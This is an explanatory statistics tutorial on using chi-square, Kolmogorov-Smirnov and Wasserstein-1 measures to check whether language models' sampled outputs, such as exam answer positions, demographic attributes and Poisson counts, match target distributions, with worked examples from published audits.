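# Choosing goodness-of-fit tests and distances for checking a generative model's outputs: chi-square, two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein-1

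## How a model's outputs are compared with a target distribution

Suppose someone asks a language model for 1,000 draws from a target distribution, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model samples faithfully, about 500 of the numbers should be above zero, about 680 between −1 and 1, and only about 23 above 2. Any single number is possible under this distribution, even an unusual one like 2.7, so the outputs have to be judged as a collection. Goodness-of-fit tests are the standard statistical procedures for judging a collection against its target distribution, and distances between distributions measure how far off the collection is.

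The check matters whenever someone treats the outputs as a sample. For example, researchers who simulate opinion surveys give a model a short description of a respondent and count each reply as one draw from the answers such people would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked each simulated respondent the same question 50 times. For 57% of the respondent-question pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times, although each description listed only six demographic traits, which many real people with different opinions share. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* that biased sampling also leaves gaps in synthetic training data, and that these gaps carry over into models trained on it.

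In a multiple-choice exam, the correct answers should fall evenly on A to D, or test-takers can gain by guessing the most common letter. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that Google's Gemini models put the correct answer at C far too often. They also told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who had worked out which server a model inspected least would get through 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly.

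Researchers have reported this failure since at least 2023, when Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked two OpenAI models for uniform numbers between 0 and 1 and got visibly lumpy histograms. They credited a 2022 online essay by a writer called Janus with the observation that some models have a favourite number, 42. Several papers from 2025, which Jang and colleagues credit, reported that models describe a distribution better than they sample from it, and work from 2026 supported this finding. Gu and colleagues found that some models showed a good grasp of the target in their written reasoning but missed it in their answers. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o described a 70/30 choice correctly but picked the first option in all 200 calls that asked it to choose. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning,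 the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All 15 chose random integers less evenly after tuning, and the usual favourite between 1 and 10 was 7.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None reliably followed stated probabilities unaided, but all six came close once they could call a random-number generator. Outputs still need checking when a model uses a tool. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python code, the same digits kept coming back, apparently because the software environment restarted the generator from the same point on every call.

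### Targets and cumulative distributions

A discrete target covers separate values or categories, each with its own probability, such as the letters A to D, the digits 0 to 9, or heads and tails. A continuous target covers every value in a range. Counting how often each value occurs works only for discrete targets, because the probability of drawing any exact number, such as 0.5, from a normal distribution is zero. For a continuous target, an auditor must either group the values into ranges or use a description that does not depend on single values.

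The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the probability of a value at or below each number x. For a standard normal target, the CDF is 0.16 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at 1. The empirical CDF gives the share of values in a sample that are at or below x. Both require ordered values, so neither applies to a target over unordered categories such as coat colours.

Ten invented outputs, sorted, will serve for the rest of the vocabulary:

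−0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4

The empirical CDF of the ten values is a step function. It is 0 below −0.4, rises by 0.1 at each value, and reaches 1 at 1.4. At zero it is 0.1, while the target's CDF is 0.5. Nine of the ten values are positive, compared with an expected five under the target.

### What a hypothesis test decides

Suppose nine of a model's ten outputs are positive, while the target distribution gives positive values with probability one half. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the outputs came from a perfect sampler, a source of independent draws from exactly the target distribution. The auditor then picks a test statistic, a single number computed from the outputs, and works out how it would vary if the null hypothesis were true. In this example, the statistic is the number of positive outputs. A perfect sampler would be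 equally likely to produce any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of positive and negative values. Ten of these patterns have nine positives, one has ten, and another eleven are just as lopsided toward negatives. The p-value is the probability that a perfect sampler would give a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, which here is 22/1,024, or about 0.021.

The auditor compares the p-value with a significance level, written α, which should be fixed before anyone looks at the outputs. If the p-value falls below α, the test rejects the outputs. With α = 0.05 the ten numbers fail. With α = 0.01 the same ten numbers pass. The significance level is also the price of the procedure, since it is the nominal rate at which the test rejects a perfect sampler. (The actual rate can be lower. Eight positives out of ten already give a p-value of 0.11, so at α = 0.05 this little test rejects only on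 nine or more of one sign, and a perfect sampler fails it 2.1% of the time.)

When no simple formula gives the p-value, it can be estimated by simulation. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six AI systems for six numbers from 1 to 49, about 200 times each, and scored how widely each system spread its numbers. He then simulated 20,000 datasets of fair tickets for each sample size, and none was as concentrated as the real outputs. By convention the observed dataset counts as one of the possibilities, so the p-value was 1/20,001, about 0.00005. Many published results are similarly extreme. For the normal distribution in the opening request, Gu and colleagues collected 1,024 answers from Gemini 3.0 Pro and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁴², far below any commonly used α.

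When a test does not reject the target distribution, it has found too little evidence of a difference in these outputs using this statistic, which does not show that the outputs match the target. Gu and colleagues mistakenly wrote in a March 2026 preprint that a p-value above 0.05 indicates "high 95% confidence" that the outputs follow the target, and a later version corrected the sentence. In one of the preprint's experiments, each prompt included a ready-made random number, so the model only had to convert it into a digit from 0 to 9. Four Qwen3 models of different sizes all had a p-value of 0.23. Most likely, all four converted the same supplied numbers correctly, and the p-value reflects chance variation in those numbers, not a 23% chance that the models' digits were uniform.

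Power is the probability that a test rejects outputs that do differ from the target in a given way. Suppose a model's numbers should be positive half the time but are positive 70% of the time. A test that counts the positives at α = 0.05 detects this large fault only 15% of the time with ten outputs, but 98% of the time with 100. Passing the test with ten outputs is therefore very weak evidence that the model matches the target, and careful authors state what their test could have detected. Foster reports that the 1,440 replies he pooled from each open-weight model, for each version of a two-option game, gave about an 88% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point departure from an even split.

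A larger sample does not always help, because a test can detect only differences that affect its statistic. For example, if the target is a bell curve centred on zero, a test that only counts positive outputs would pass a model whose outputs were always −0.1 or 0.1, in equal numbers, at any sample size, even though those outputs look nothing like the target.

The tests so far have been one-sample tests, which compare the outputs with a known formula. A two-sample test compares them with reference draws that an ordinary numerical library has produced from the target. This is convenient when a distribution is easier to simulate than to write down, but the reference draws add random error of their own. Suppose ten reference draws happen to include five positive and five negative values. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two sets of counts, then gives the nine-to-one outputs a p-value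 of 0.14, so the test does not reject them even at α = 0.05. More reference draws reduce this added error, and generating them takes almost no compute compared with extra calls to a model.

### Batch generation and independent requests

An auditor who wants 1,000 outputs can get them in two ways. In batch generation, the auditor requests all the samples in one prompt and the model writes them in a single response. With independent requests, each sample comes from a separate call with no access to the others. Zhao and colleagues used both methods in their audit of eleven models. For batch generation, they told the model to act as a random number generator and produce exactly 1,000 independent samples. For single calls, they asked for exactly one random number and nothing else. Renda and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2023, calling the methods autoregressive and non-autoregressive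 sampling.

The two methods test different abilities. In a batch, the model generates each number with all the earlier ones in its context, so it can correct a shortage of negatives. A single call has no earlier numbers to draw on, so its output shows only what the model tends to produce first. The choice also matters because the null hypothesis is that the draws both follow the target and are independent of one another. Separate calls are more or less independent by construction. The main exception is when a provider stores answers and returns them again for a repeated prompt, which Żatuchin says he did not rule out for his lottery tickets.

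Outputs in a batch may not be independent. Foster also tested a setup between a batch and independent calls, in which each separate call showed the model its own earlier choices. Google's Gemma 4, told to choose evenly between two letters ten times, produced exactly five of each in all 48 sequences. Each sequence would pass a test of its counts, even though a fair coin splits evenly in only about a quarter of ten-toss sequences and would almost never do so in all 48.

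### Detecting a difference and measuring it

Audits of generative models often use three measures, each of which reduces a comparison to one number. The chi-square statistic (χ²) is for discrete targets. It is calculated by squaring the gap between the observed and expected counts in each category, dividing by the expected count, and summing the results. For the ten numbers above, sorted into positive and negative, it is 6.4. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic (D) is the largest vertical gap between two CDFs. Here it is 0.44, and the gap occurs just below 0.1. The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) is the area between the two CDFs, which equals the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is about 0.61.

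Auditors normally convert the chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics into p-values and report the Wasserstein-1 distance as it stands, because whether a difference is detectable and how large it is are separate questions. A p-value helps answer the first but is a poor guide to the second, since it depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. If the target is 50% positive, 7 positives out of 10 give a p-value of 0.34 and 70 out of 100 give 0.00008, although the proportion is 70% in both cases. With enough outputs, a test will reject a model for a departure too small to matter, and with too few it will pass a bad model.

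A distance has a different weakness. It is never zero in practice, even for a perfect sampler, because finite samples are uneven. Ten perfect draws from this normal distribution would give a W1 of about 0.4 on average, so most of the 0.61 could be luck. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) corrects for this by measuring total variation distance, the share of probability that sits on the wrong outcomes, and subtracting the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. Foster's results show why this baseline is needed. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed the stated probabilities by 2.13 percentage points on average when given a random-number generator, against 16.80 without one. Exact sampling would have missed by about 2.5 points at that sample size, so the 2.13 is not evidence of a remaining flaw.

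When a model's weights are public and it answers with a short number without reasoning first, an auditor can read off the probability of every possible answer. Ansari did this for integers up to 100, adding up the probabilities of the usual ways of writing each one. These probabilities have no sampling noise, so the auditor can report the distance from the target distribution without a significance test. Most audits have to work from samples, because commercial models rarely give this access and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single short list of probabilities to read.

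## Answer positions in exam questions: the chi-square test on a few categories

People who write multiple-choice questions tend to hide the correct answer in the middle. *Guess where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that writers of single questions preferred middle positions to the ends by as much as 3 or 4 to 1. Language models have a similar bias. Because there are only four possible positions, the chi-square test is the usual way to check for it.

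Zhao and colleagues had six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, write 1,000 medical questions each, one per independent request. The prompt asked for four options with one correct answer, and said that the correct answer "should be evenly distributed among A, B, C, D". A model could not see its other 999 answers, so it could comply only by picking the position at random, and none of the six managed to do so. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each position and the paper's chi-square statistic.

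| Model | A | B | C | D | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 46.8 | 35.1 | 5.5 | 444.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.2 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 7.0 | 307.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.9 | 28.2 | 36.8 | 18.1 | 105.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8 | 35.6 | 31.5 | 11.1 | 143.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 28.6 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 6.4 | 265.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5 | 27.7 | 54.6 | 13.2 | 577.2 |
| Target | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | – |

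GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions, so a student who knew no medicine could get that score by always answering C. All six models put at least 65% of correct answers at B or C, compared with 50% for an even spread. GPT-4o put 81.9% there, close to the roughly 80% in three other sets of questions it wrote for *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025).

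### From four counts to one number

Each expected count is the number of outputs n multiplied by the target probability, which gives 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 for every category here. The remaining steps for GPT-4o are as follows.

| Position | Observed | Expected | Gap | Gap² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 250 | −124 | 61.5 |
| B | 468 | 250 | +218 | 190.1 |
| C | 351 | 250 | +101 | 40.8 |
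| D | 55 | 250 | −195 | 152.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 444.5 |

The gaps always add up to zero, because a surplus at one position is a shortage somewhere else. Squaring them removes the signs.

The division is needed because large counts vary more by chance than small ones. A gap of 20 is unremarkable when the expected count is 1,000 and extraordinary when it is 10. The exact variance of a count, for a category with probability p, is np(1 − p), so it may seem odd to divide by np and leave out the (1 − p). Penn State's *Lesson 16*, part of an online statistics course, explains this with two categories. Let Y be the count in one of them. For large n, the gap divided by its standard deviation is approximately a standard normal value z, and its square splits into two terms:

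z² = (Y − np)² / np(1 − p) = (Y − np)² / np + (Y − np)² / n(1 − p)

The split works because 1/p + 1/(1 − p) equals 1/(p(1 − p)). The other category has an expected count of n(1 − p) and a gap of the same size with the opposite sign, so the second term is that category's squared gap divided by its expected count. Dividing each category's squared gap by the full variance and adding the results would count the same deviation twice.

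With two categories, the total and either count determine the other count, so the statistic has one degree of freedom. With k categories, k − 1 counts can vary freely, and the total then determines the last one. Karl Pearson showed in 1900 that, for a perfect sampler, the statistic approximately follows the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared independent standard normal values.

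The average of the statistic is the same number. For a perfect sampler, a squared gap averages np(1 − p), so each term averages 1 − p after division by np. These k averages add up to k − 1 because the probabilities sum to 1. With four answer positions, a perfect sampler's χ² therefore averages 3.

A perfect sampler's chi-square statistic exceeds the critical value with probability α. For three degrees of freedom, the critical value is 11.34 at α = 0.01 and 7.81 at α = 0.05. Even DeepSeek's statistic of 105.1, the lowest in the table, has a p-value of about 10⁻²². These p-values rely on the normal approximation, for which Penn State gives the usual rule of thumb that every expected count should be at least 5. Expected counts of 250 are well above that, but the counts for rare categories in other targets may not be.

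### Gender, ethnicity and coat colour

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues had each of the same six models write 1,000 prompts for an image generator, again one per request. Every prompt had to describe a person wearing a coat. The researchers gave the model target distributions for the person's gender, ethnicity and height and the coat's colour, and told it to sample each attribute independently.

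The gender target, from US census figures, was 49.49% men and 50.51% women. GPT-4o wrote 750 men and 250 women. The expected counts were 494.9 and 505.1, so both gaps are 255.1 in size, and

χ² = 255.1² / 494.9 + 255.1² / 505.1 = 131.5 + 128.8 = 260.3

as the paper reports. (Its table rounds the target to 49.5%, which would give 260.1.) With one degree of freedom the critical value at α = 0.01 is 6.63. The equivalent z-score may be easier to picture: a perfect sampler's count of men would have a standard deviation of 15.8, and GPT-4o was 16.1 standard deviations too high.

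DeepSeek wrote 60.4% men in this task and failed with a χ² of 47.6. The researchers then tested each attribute in its own prompt on five of the models, leaving out GPT-4o. DeepSeek wrote 51.9% men in that test, giving a χ² of 2.3 and a p-value of 0.127, the only pass at any common significance level among 20 single-attribute tests. Even this pass doesn't establish a close match to the target, because the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's underlying share of men runs from 48.8% to 55.0%.

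Only DeepSeek did better on gender when it was the only attribute than when it was one of four. Llama-3.3 went from 31.7% men in the joint task to 3.1% in the gender-only task, where Llama-4-Scout generated 1,000 women.

Because chi-square divides by expected counts, a small gap in a rare category can add more to the statistic than a larger gap in a common one, as the ethnicity results show. In the joint task, Qwen3 came fairly close to the census shares, with 57.2% white people against a target of 57.5%. Its χ² is still about 62, far above the critical value of 13.28 for five categories. It wrote 71 too many Hispanic people, which adds 25 to the statistic. It also wrote only 2 people in the "other" category where the target implied 34, and that smaller gap adds 30, nearly half the total. The other models made larger errors. GPT-4o, for example, wrote no Hispanic people against a target of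 20%, and 33.5% Asian people against a target of 6.5%.

The fit was worst for coat colour, which should have been spread evenly over seven colours. Llama-3.3 chose green 96% of the time in the joint task and 98.4% of the time when colour was the only attribute. The second result gives a χ² of 5,779.6, out of a maximum of 6,000 for 1,000 outputs and seven equally likely colours.

### Measuring the size of the bias

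For a fixed bias, χ² grows in proportion to the sample size. If the percentages stay the same while n doubles, each gap between the observed and expected counts doubles, and its square quadruples. The expected counts only double, so χ² doubles. With 100 questions in nearly the same proportions (17, 28, 37 and 18), DeepSeek would have had a χ² of 10.6 and passed at α = 0.01.

Total variation distance does not grow with n in this way. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between observed and target shares. For GPT-4o's answer positions:

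(0.124 + 0.218 + 0.101 + 0.195) / 2 = 0.319

Evening out the 1,000 questions would require moving the correct answer in 319 of them. For GPT-4o's image prompts, the distance is 0.255 because 255 of the men would have to be changed to women.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen's measure w is more closely related to the test, since it is the square root of χ²/n. It is 0.667 for GPT-4o's answer positions and 0.510 for gender. Cohen suggested calling 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. These labels are conventions from behavioural research and do not indicate how much bias an exam can tolerate.

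The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-4o and GPT-OSS have almost the same total variation, at 0.319 and 0.323, but GPT-OSS has a higher w, 0.760 against 0.667. Most of GPT-OSS's surplus is at position C, while GPT-4o's is split between B and C, and w squares the gaps, so one large gap counts for more than two moderate ones. The concentrated bias is also worse in an exam because it makes the right answer easier to guess.

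*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) reports χ² for ten language models, alongside RStd, which equals w when the target is even, and BSD, which is twice the total variation distance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more biased on reading-comprehension questions than on questions about school subjects, with a w of 0.85 compared with 0.70 and a total variation distance of 0.425 compared with 0.345. Its χ² was nevertheless lower on the reading questions, at 365.2 compared with 494.5, because there were only about half as many of them as the roughly 1,000 school-subject questions.

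Comparing tasks with different numbers of categories is harder, because χ² and w can be larger when there are more categories. When Zhao and colleagues tested attributes one at a time, Qwen3 chose blue for 53.8% of its coats, with a χ² of 1,373 and a w of 1.17. Llama-4-Scout's 1,000 women produced lower values, a χ² of 980 and a w of 0.99. By total variation, however, Llama-4-Scout's failure is larger, at 0.495 against 0.404. Total variation has the same meaning in both tasks, because it is the share of outputs that would have to change category to match the target distribution.

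With 1,000 questions, a perfect sampler would still have a total variation of about 0.022 and a w of about 0.05, far below DeepSeek's values of 0.150 and 0.324. With 40 questions, the length of an ordinary exam, a perfect sampler's total variation would average about 0.11.

### Finding which positions are off

To see where the bias lies, an auditor can look at the standardised residual for each category. This is the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by its standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)), which is 13.7 for the exam questions. For a perfect sampler, each residual behaves like a standard normal value. With four residuals, a cut-off of about 3 in either direction keeps the chance of any false alarm near 1%.

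| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −9.1 | +15.9 | +7.4 | −14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −5.9 | +2.3 | +8.6 | −5.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +2.6 | +12.6 | −1.7 | −13.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −15.0 | +2.0 | +21.6 | −8.6 |

Llama-4-Scout departs from an even split almost entirely by putting too many answers at B and too few at D. Its 22.7% at C is within the range expected by chance, and so is GPT-OSS's 27.7% at B, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that no model approaches 25% at any position is too strong.

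Biases can also differ between subjects and partly cancel when an auditor pools the questions. In the study by Tang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 200 questions in each of five school subjects. The history questions alone gave a χ² of 329.0, but all 1,000 questions gave only 294.1. Most of the ten models also leaned towards A in mathematics, though several favoured B or C overall. The usual p-values are only rough because these models wrote many questions per response, but the case for checking each subject separately does not depend on them.

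### The smallest tilt that 1,000 questions can detect

Every model in the exam experiment failed by a wide margin, but a future model could pass and still be biased. When the true probabilities differ from the target, χ² approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is shifted upwards by an amount that depends on n·w², where w is now calculated from the true probabilities. With four categories and α = 0.01, the test has 80% power when n·w² = 15.46. For 1,000 questions, this corresponds to w = 0.124, so a model with that much bias would still pass about 20% of the time.

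Turning this into percentages requires an assumption about the shape of the bias. If one position gains δ and the other three each lose δ/3, then

w² = (δ² + 3(δ/3)²) / 0.25 = 16δ²/3

Setting w to 0.124 gives a δ of 0.054, so the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a model that put 30.4% of correct answers at one letter and 23.2% at each of the others. If the bias is shared between B and C, as it often is, the test would have the same chance of detecting a smaller tilt at each letter, with about 28.1% of correct answers at each of B and C and 21.9% at each of A and D.

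Passing the test on 1,000 questions therefore rules out biases about as large as those in the table, but the test could easily miss a bias that adds two or three percentage points to a guesser's score. With 100 questions, the favoured letter would have to be the correct answer about 42% of the time for the test to have the same chance of detecting the bias.

### Even keys and random keys

An answer key with exactly 250 correct answers at each letter would have a χ² of zero and pass, like the too-even letter sequences that Foster got from Gemma 4. This matters because "evenly distributed" can mean that every letter is equally likely to be correct on each question, or that each letter appears equally often in the finished exam. The null hypothesis of the chi-square test is the first of these.

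Exam boards have traditionally preferred answer keys that spread the correct answers evenly across positions over random keys. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, examined ten real SATs, the American college admission test, and found that nine of the ten keys were more even than a typical random key. Across 1,280 questions, the correct answer never stayed at one position more than three times in a row, although chance would have produced about seven longer runs. Test-takers can exploit this by answering the questions they know, counting how often they used each letter, and filling in the rest with the least-used letter. In simulations, this added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score. Bar-Hillel and Attali recommend random keys, which no guessing strategy can beat. An auditor can check for excessive evenness by looking for an unusually small χ². With four positions, a perfect sampler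 gives a χ² below 0.115 only 1% of the time.

Language models can produce fairly even answer keys when they write a whole set of questions in one response. When Tang and colleagues added an instruction to balance the answers across the set, the bias of DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro fell to nearly zero on the reading questions. Smaller models improved less. But if a model balances the answers by keeping count of them, its keys will have the same weakness as the SAT's.

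The safer remedy is to have ordinary code place the answers. In *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a set of Portuguese law questions written by GPT-4o, the correct answer was the second option far too often until the makers shuffled the options. Eighteen questions had options that could stop making sense when reordered, such as "None of the above" or "Both options a) and b) are possible". The makers left questions with cross-references between options unchanged, and where the last option was "none" or "all of the above", they shuffled only the options before it.

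## Counts and random characters: discrete targets with many or rare values

The exam questions had only four possible answer positions, each with an expected count of 250. Other discrete targets have many possible values, some of them very rare. The Poisson distribution, for example, is the standard model for counts of independent events, such as hourly calls to a helpdesk, and has no upper limit. Zhao and colleagues' audit of eleven models included a Poisson distribution with mean 5 as one of three discrete targets. All eleven models failed the chi-square test on this target, both in batch generation and with independent requests.

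The probability of the value k is e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / k!, which gives these expected counts for 1,000 draws:

| Value | Expected | Value | Expected | Value | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6 | 146.2 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 33.7 | 7 | 104.4 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 84.2 | 8 | 65.3 | 14 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 140.4 | 9 | 36.3 | 15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 175.5 | 10 | 18.1 | 16 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 175.5 | 11 | 8.2 | 17 or more | 0.02 |

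The expected count is below 5 for every value from 12 upwards. χ² divides by the expected counts, so one output in a rare cell can make the statistic large. A single output of 17 or more adds (1 − 0.02)² / 0.02, or about 48. With the 18 cells in the table, the critical value at α = 0.01 is 33.4, so that output alone causes a rejection. About 2% of samples from a perfect sampler contain such an output, so the test rejects a perfect sampler at least twice as often as the intended 1%.

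The p-value can be wrong by far more than that. If the other cells add a typical 16, χ² is 64, and the chi-square distribution gives a p-value below one in a million. The correct p-value is about 0.01, because roughly one perfect sample in 50 has an output of 17 or more, and about half of those have a χ² of at least 64.

The simplest remedy is to merge the rare values. Together, the values from 12 upwards have an expected count of 5.45, which leaves 13 cells: 0 to 11, and "12 or more". An exact formula for the variance of χ² shows how much this helps. For a perfect sampler and k cells with probabilities pᵢ, the variance is

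2(k − 1) + (Σ 1/pᵢ − k² − 2k + 2) / n

The chi-square distribution has a variance of 2(k − 1), so the remaining term in the test statistic's variance is the error of the approximation. A rare cell makes this term large because it includes 1/pᵢ. With 18 cells, the statistic's variance is 114, compared with 34 for the chi-square distribution. With 13 cells, it is 24.4, compared with 24.

Merging also discards information, since five outputs of 12 then count the same as five outputs of 400. The auditor should choose the cells before looking at the outputs, because anyone who tries several groupings can usually find one that gives the result they prefer.

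### Where the rule of five comes from

The usual rule that every expected count should be at least 5 goes back to the statistician William Cochran. In *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit*, Cochran (1952) reviewed the research on minimum expected counts and acknowledged that 5 seemed arbitrary. His own rule was more lenient than the version in most textbooks. He allowed expected counts as low as 1 if no more than about a fifth of the cells were below 5 (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018, *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*). He accepted an exact p-value between 0.04 and 0.06 when the chi-square table gives 0.05, and between 0.007 and 0.015 when it gives 0.01.

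By this standard, an auditor of the Poisson outputs could keep 12 as a separate cell and merge only values of 13 and above. Two of the 14 cells would then have expected counts below 5 (3.4 and 2.0). Merging only values of 14 and above would break the rule, because the merged cell's expected count would be 0.7.

Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked the rule on 1.3 million contingency tables, which cross one set of categories with another, such as treatment with outcome. They calculated the exact probability of exceeding the 5% critical value in each table. This probability mostly stayed within Cochran's limits for 2 × 4, 2 × 5 and 3 × 3 tables. It often fell outside them for 2 × 3 tables, but only 73 of about a million were outside the wider range of 0.03 to 0.07. *A Monte Carlo comparison of categorical tests of independence* (2020) argues that analysts should ignore the condition on the share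 of cells with expected counts below 5.

Both works study tests of independence between two variables, so they are only indirect evidence about comparing outputs with a fixed target. They also do not show that very small expected counts are safe. *Goodness of fit statistics for sparse contingency tables* (2010) reports simulations with 400 draws over 100 categories, including a target where 20 categories had expected counts of 0.08. The statistic's 95% point could rise far above the tabulated 123.2. The variance formula also gives 439 for that target, well above the 198 that the approximation assumes.

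### Simulating the p-value

An auditor can avoid the rule by simulating the p-value, as Żatuchin did for lottery tickets. For the Poisson target, each simulated dataset is 1,000 draws from the true distribution, sorted into the chosen cells. With 20,000 datasets, the standard error of a p-value near 0.01 is about 0.0007. The R language includes this procedure, and *Clusterability test for categorical data* (2023) used it with 20,000 repetitions because some of its datasets had expected counts that were too small.

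Even large samples can require simulated p-values. *Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022) analysed 15 million droplets, and the rarest combinations of microbes still had expected counts below 5. Compared with p-values from a billion simulated datasets, the chi-square approximation appeared to exaggerate departures from the null hypothesis.

Simulating the p-value gives the right rate of false alarms, but it does not make a poor statistic sensitive. When many cells are nearly empty, their random variation can hide a real difference in the common ones, a weakness that commenters discussed under the blog post *chi square fail when many cells have small expected values* (2011). In *A comparison of the discrete Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Euclidean distance*, Carruth, Tygert and Ward (2012) compared the genotypes of 8,297 people with the frequencies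 expected under random mating. Of the 45 possible genotypes, 17 did not occur in the sample. The simulated p-value was 0.693 for χ² and 0.039 for the sum of squared differences between observed and expected shares, which, unlike χ², does not divide each squared difference by the expected share. Merging rare categories can therefore be worthwhile even when the auditor simulates the p-value.

### Outputs that the target does not allow

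A model asked for a Poisson count may return −1, 4.7 or text instead of a number. A perfect sampler never produces an impossible value, so a single one disproves the null hypothesis at any significance level. This conclusion doesn't require computing χ², which would involve dividing by the output's expected count of zero.

That verdict is often too strict, because the auditor may not mind a few badly formatted answers. In that case, it is better to report both the share of invalid outputs and a chi-square test on the valid ones, with the expected counts recalculated for the smaller total. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are invalid, the chi-square test uses the other 980. Dropping the 20 without reporting them would make the model look better than it is. The auditor can also choose a tolerable rate in advance, such as 0.5%, and add "invalid" to the target as a category with that probability.

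A Poisson distribution allows an output of 400 in principle, so it would go into the "12 or more" cell and count the same as an output of 12. The auditor should therefore also look at the largest outputs directly.

### Unordered categories: the KS statistic depends on the labels

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, needs no cells, so it avoids the problem of small expected counts, but it compares cumulative shares, which depend on the order of the categories. Suppose four coat colours should each have 25% of the outputs, and a model produces 35% black, 15% white, 35% red and 15% blue. In that order the cumulative shares are 35, 50, 85 and 100%, against a target of 25, 50, 75 and 100%, so D is 0.10. If red is listed second, the cumulative shares are 35, 70, 85 and 100%, and D is 0.20.

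With 100 outputs, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov critical value at α = 0.05 is about 0.136. The same outputs pass with the first order and fail with the second. χ² is 16.0 for both orders, with a p-value of 0.001.

The problem grows with the number of categories. Carruth and colleagues consider m categories whose shares all miss the target by the same amount c, half of them too high and half too low. Depending on the order of the categories, D can be anywhere from c to mc/2. The largest possible D is therefore twice the smallest with four colours, and 13 times the smallest with 26 letters. Sorting the categories from the largest surplus to the largest shortage gives the highest D, which equals the total variation distance. An auditor who chose that order after seeing the outputs could not use the usual KS p-value.

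### Ordered counts: what chi-square misses

χ² ignores the order of values, which is a weakness when they have a natural order. Suppose a model generates 1,000 integers that should be uniform from 1 to 10, but each number from 1 to 5 has a share of 9% and each from 6 to 10 has 11%. χ² is 10, with a p-value of 0.35, so the model passes. The KS statistic adds up the five small shortages to give D = 0.05, and even by the standard tables its p-value is only about 0.013. If the odd numbers each had 9% and the even numbers 11%, χ² would still be 10, but D would be only 0.01.

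The chi-square and KS tests differ most when there are few outputs and many possible values. Carruth and colleagues imagine a faulty generator for a Poisson distribution with mean 100 that returns 100, 101, 102 and so on up to 109. Even the most likely value has an expected count of only 0.4 in ten draws, so ten different values near the centre are not unusual by the chi-square test, and its simulated p-value is 0.999. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.0075 because every output is at least 100, when only about half should be.

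A generator that should choose evenly among the integers from 1 to 2³² might instead count 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the target is uniform and all n outputs are different, χ² equals the number of possible values minus n, whichever values the generator produced, so it can't detect this fault. The KS test detects it immediately. A chi-square test would too if the auditor first grouped the integers into, say, 100 equal ranges.

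Neither χ² nor the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D properly measures how far values have moved. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs that should be spread evenly over the integers from 1 to 10. One writes 6 instead of 5 in 30 outputs, and the other writes 10 instead of 1 in 30. Both have a χ² of 18 and a D of 0.03. D depends on how many outputs have crossed a point, not how far they moved. Only the Wasserstein-1 distance differs, at 0.03 for the first model and 0.27 for the second.

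### Standard KS tables are too lenient for discrete targets

Even when the order is meaningful, the standard KS p-values are calculated for a continuous target. A discrete target has fewer points at which a gap between the two CDFs can arise, so D, the largest gap, tends to be smaller for a perfect sampler than it would be with a continuous target. With these p-values, the test is therefore conservative. It rejects a perfect sampler less often than α and misses more faults.

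A coin is the extreme case, because its two outcomes leave only one point to compare. If tails is 0 and heads is 1, D is the distance between the share of heads and one half. With 100 tosses at α = 0.05, the KS test rejects only if there are at least 64 heads or 64 tails, which happens with a fair coin only 0.7% of the time. An exact binomial test, which adds up the probabilities of the possible counts, rejects at 61 or more of either.

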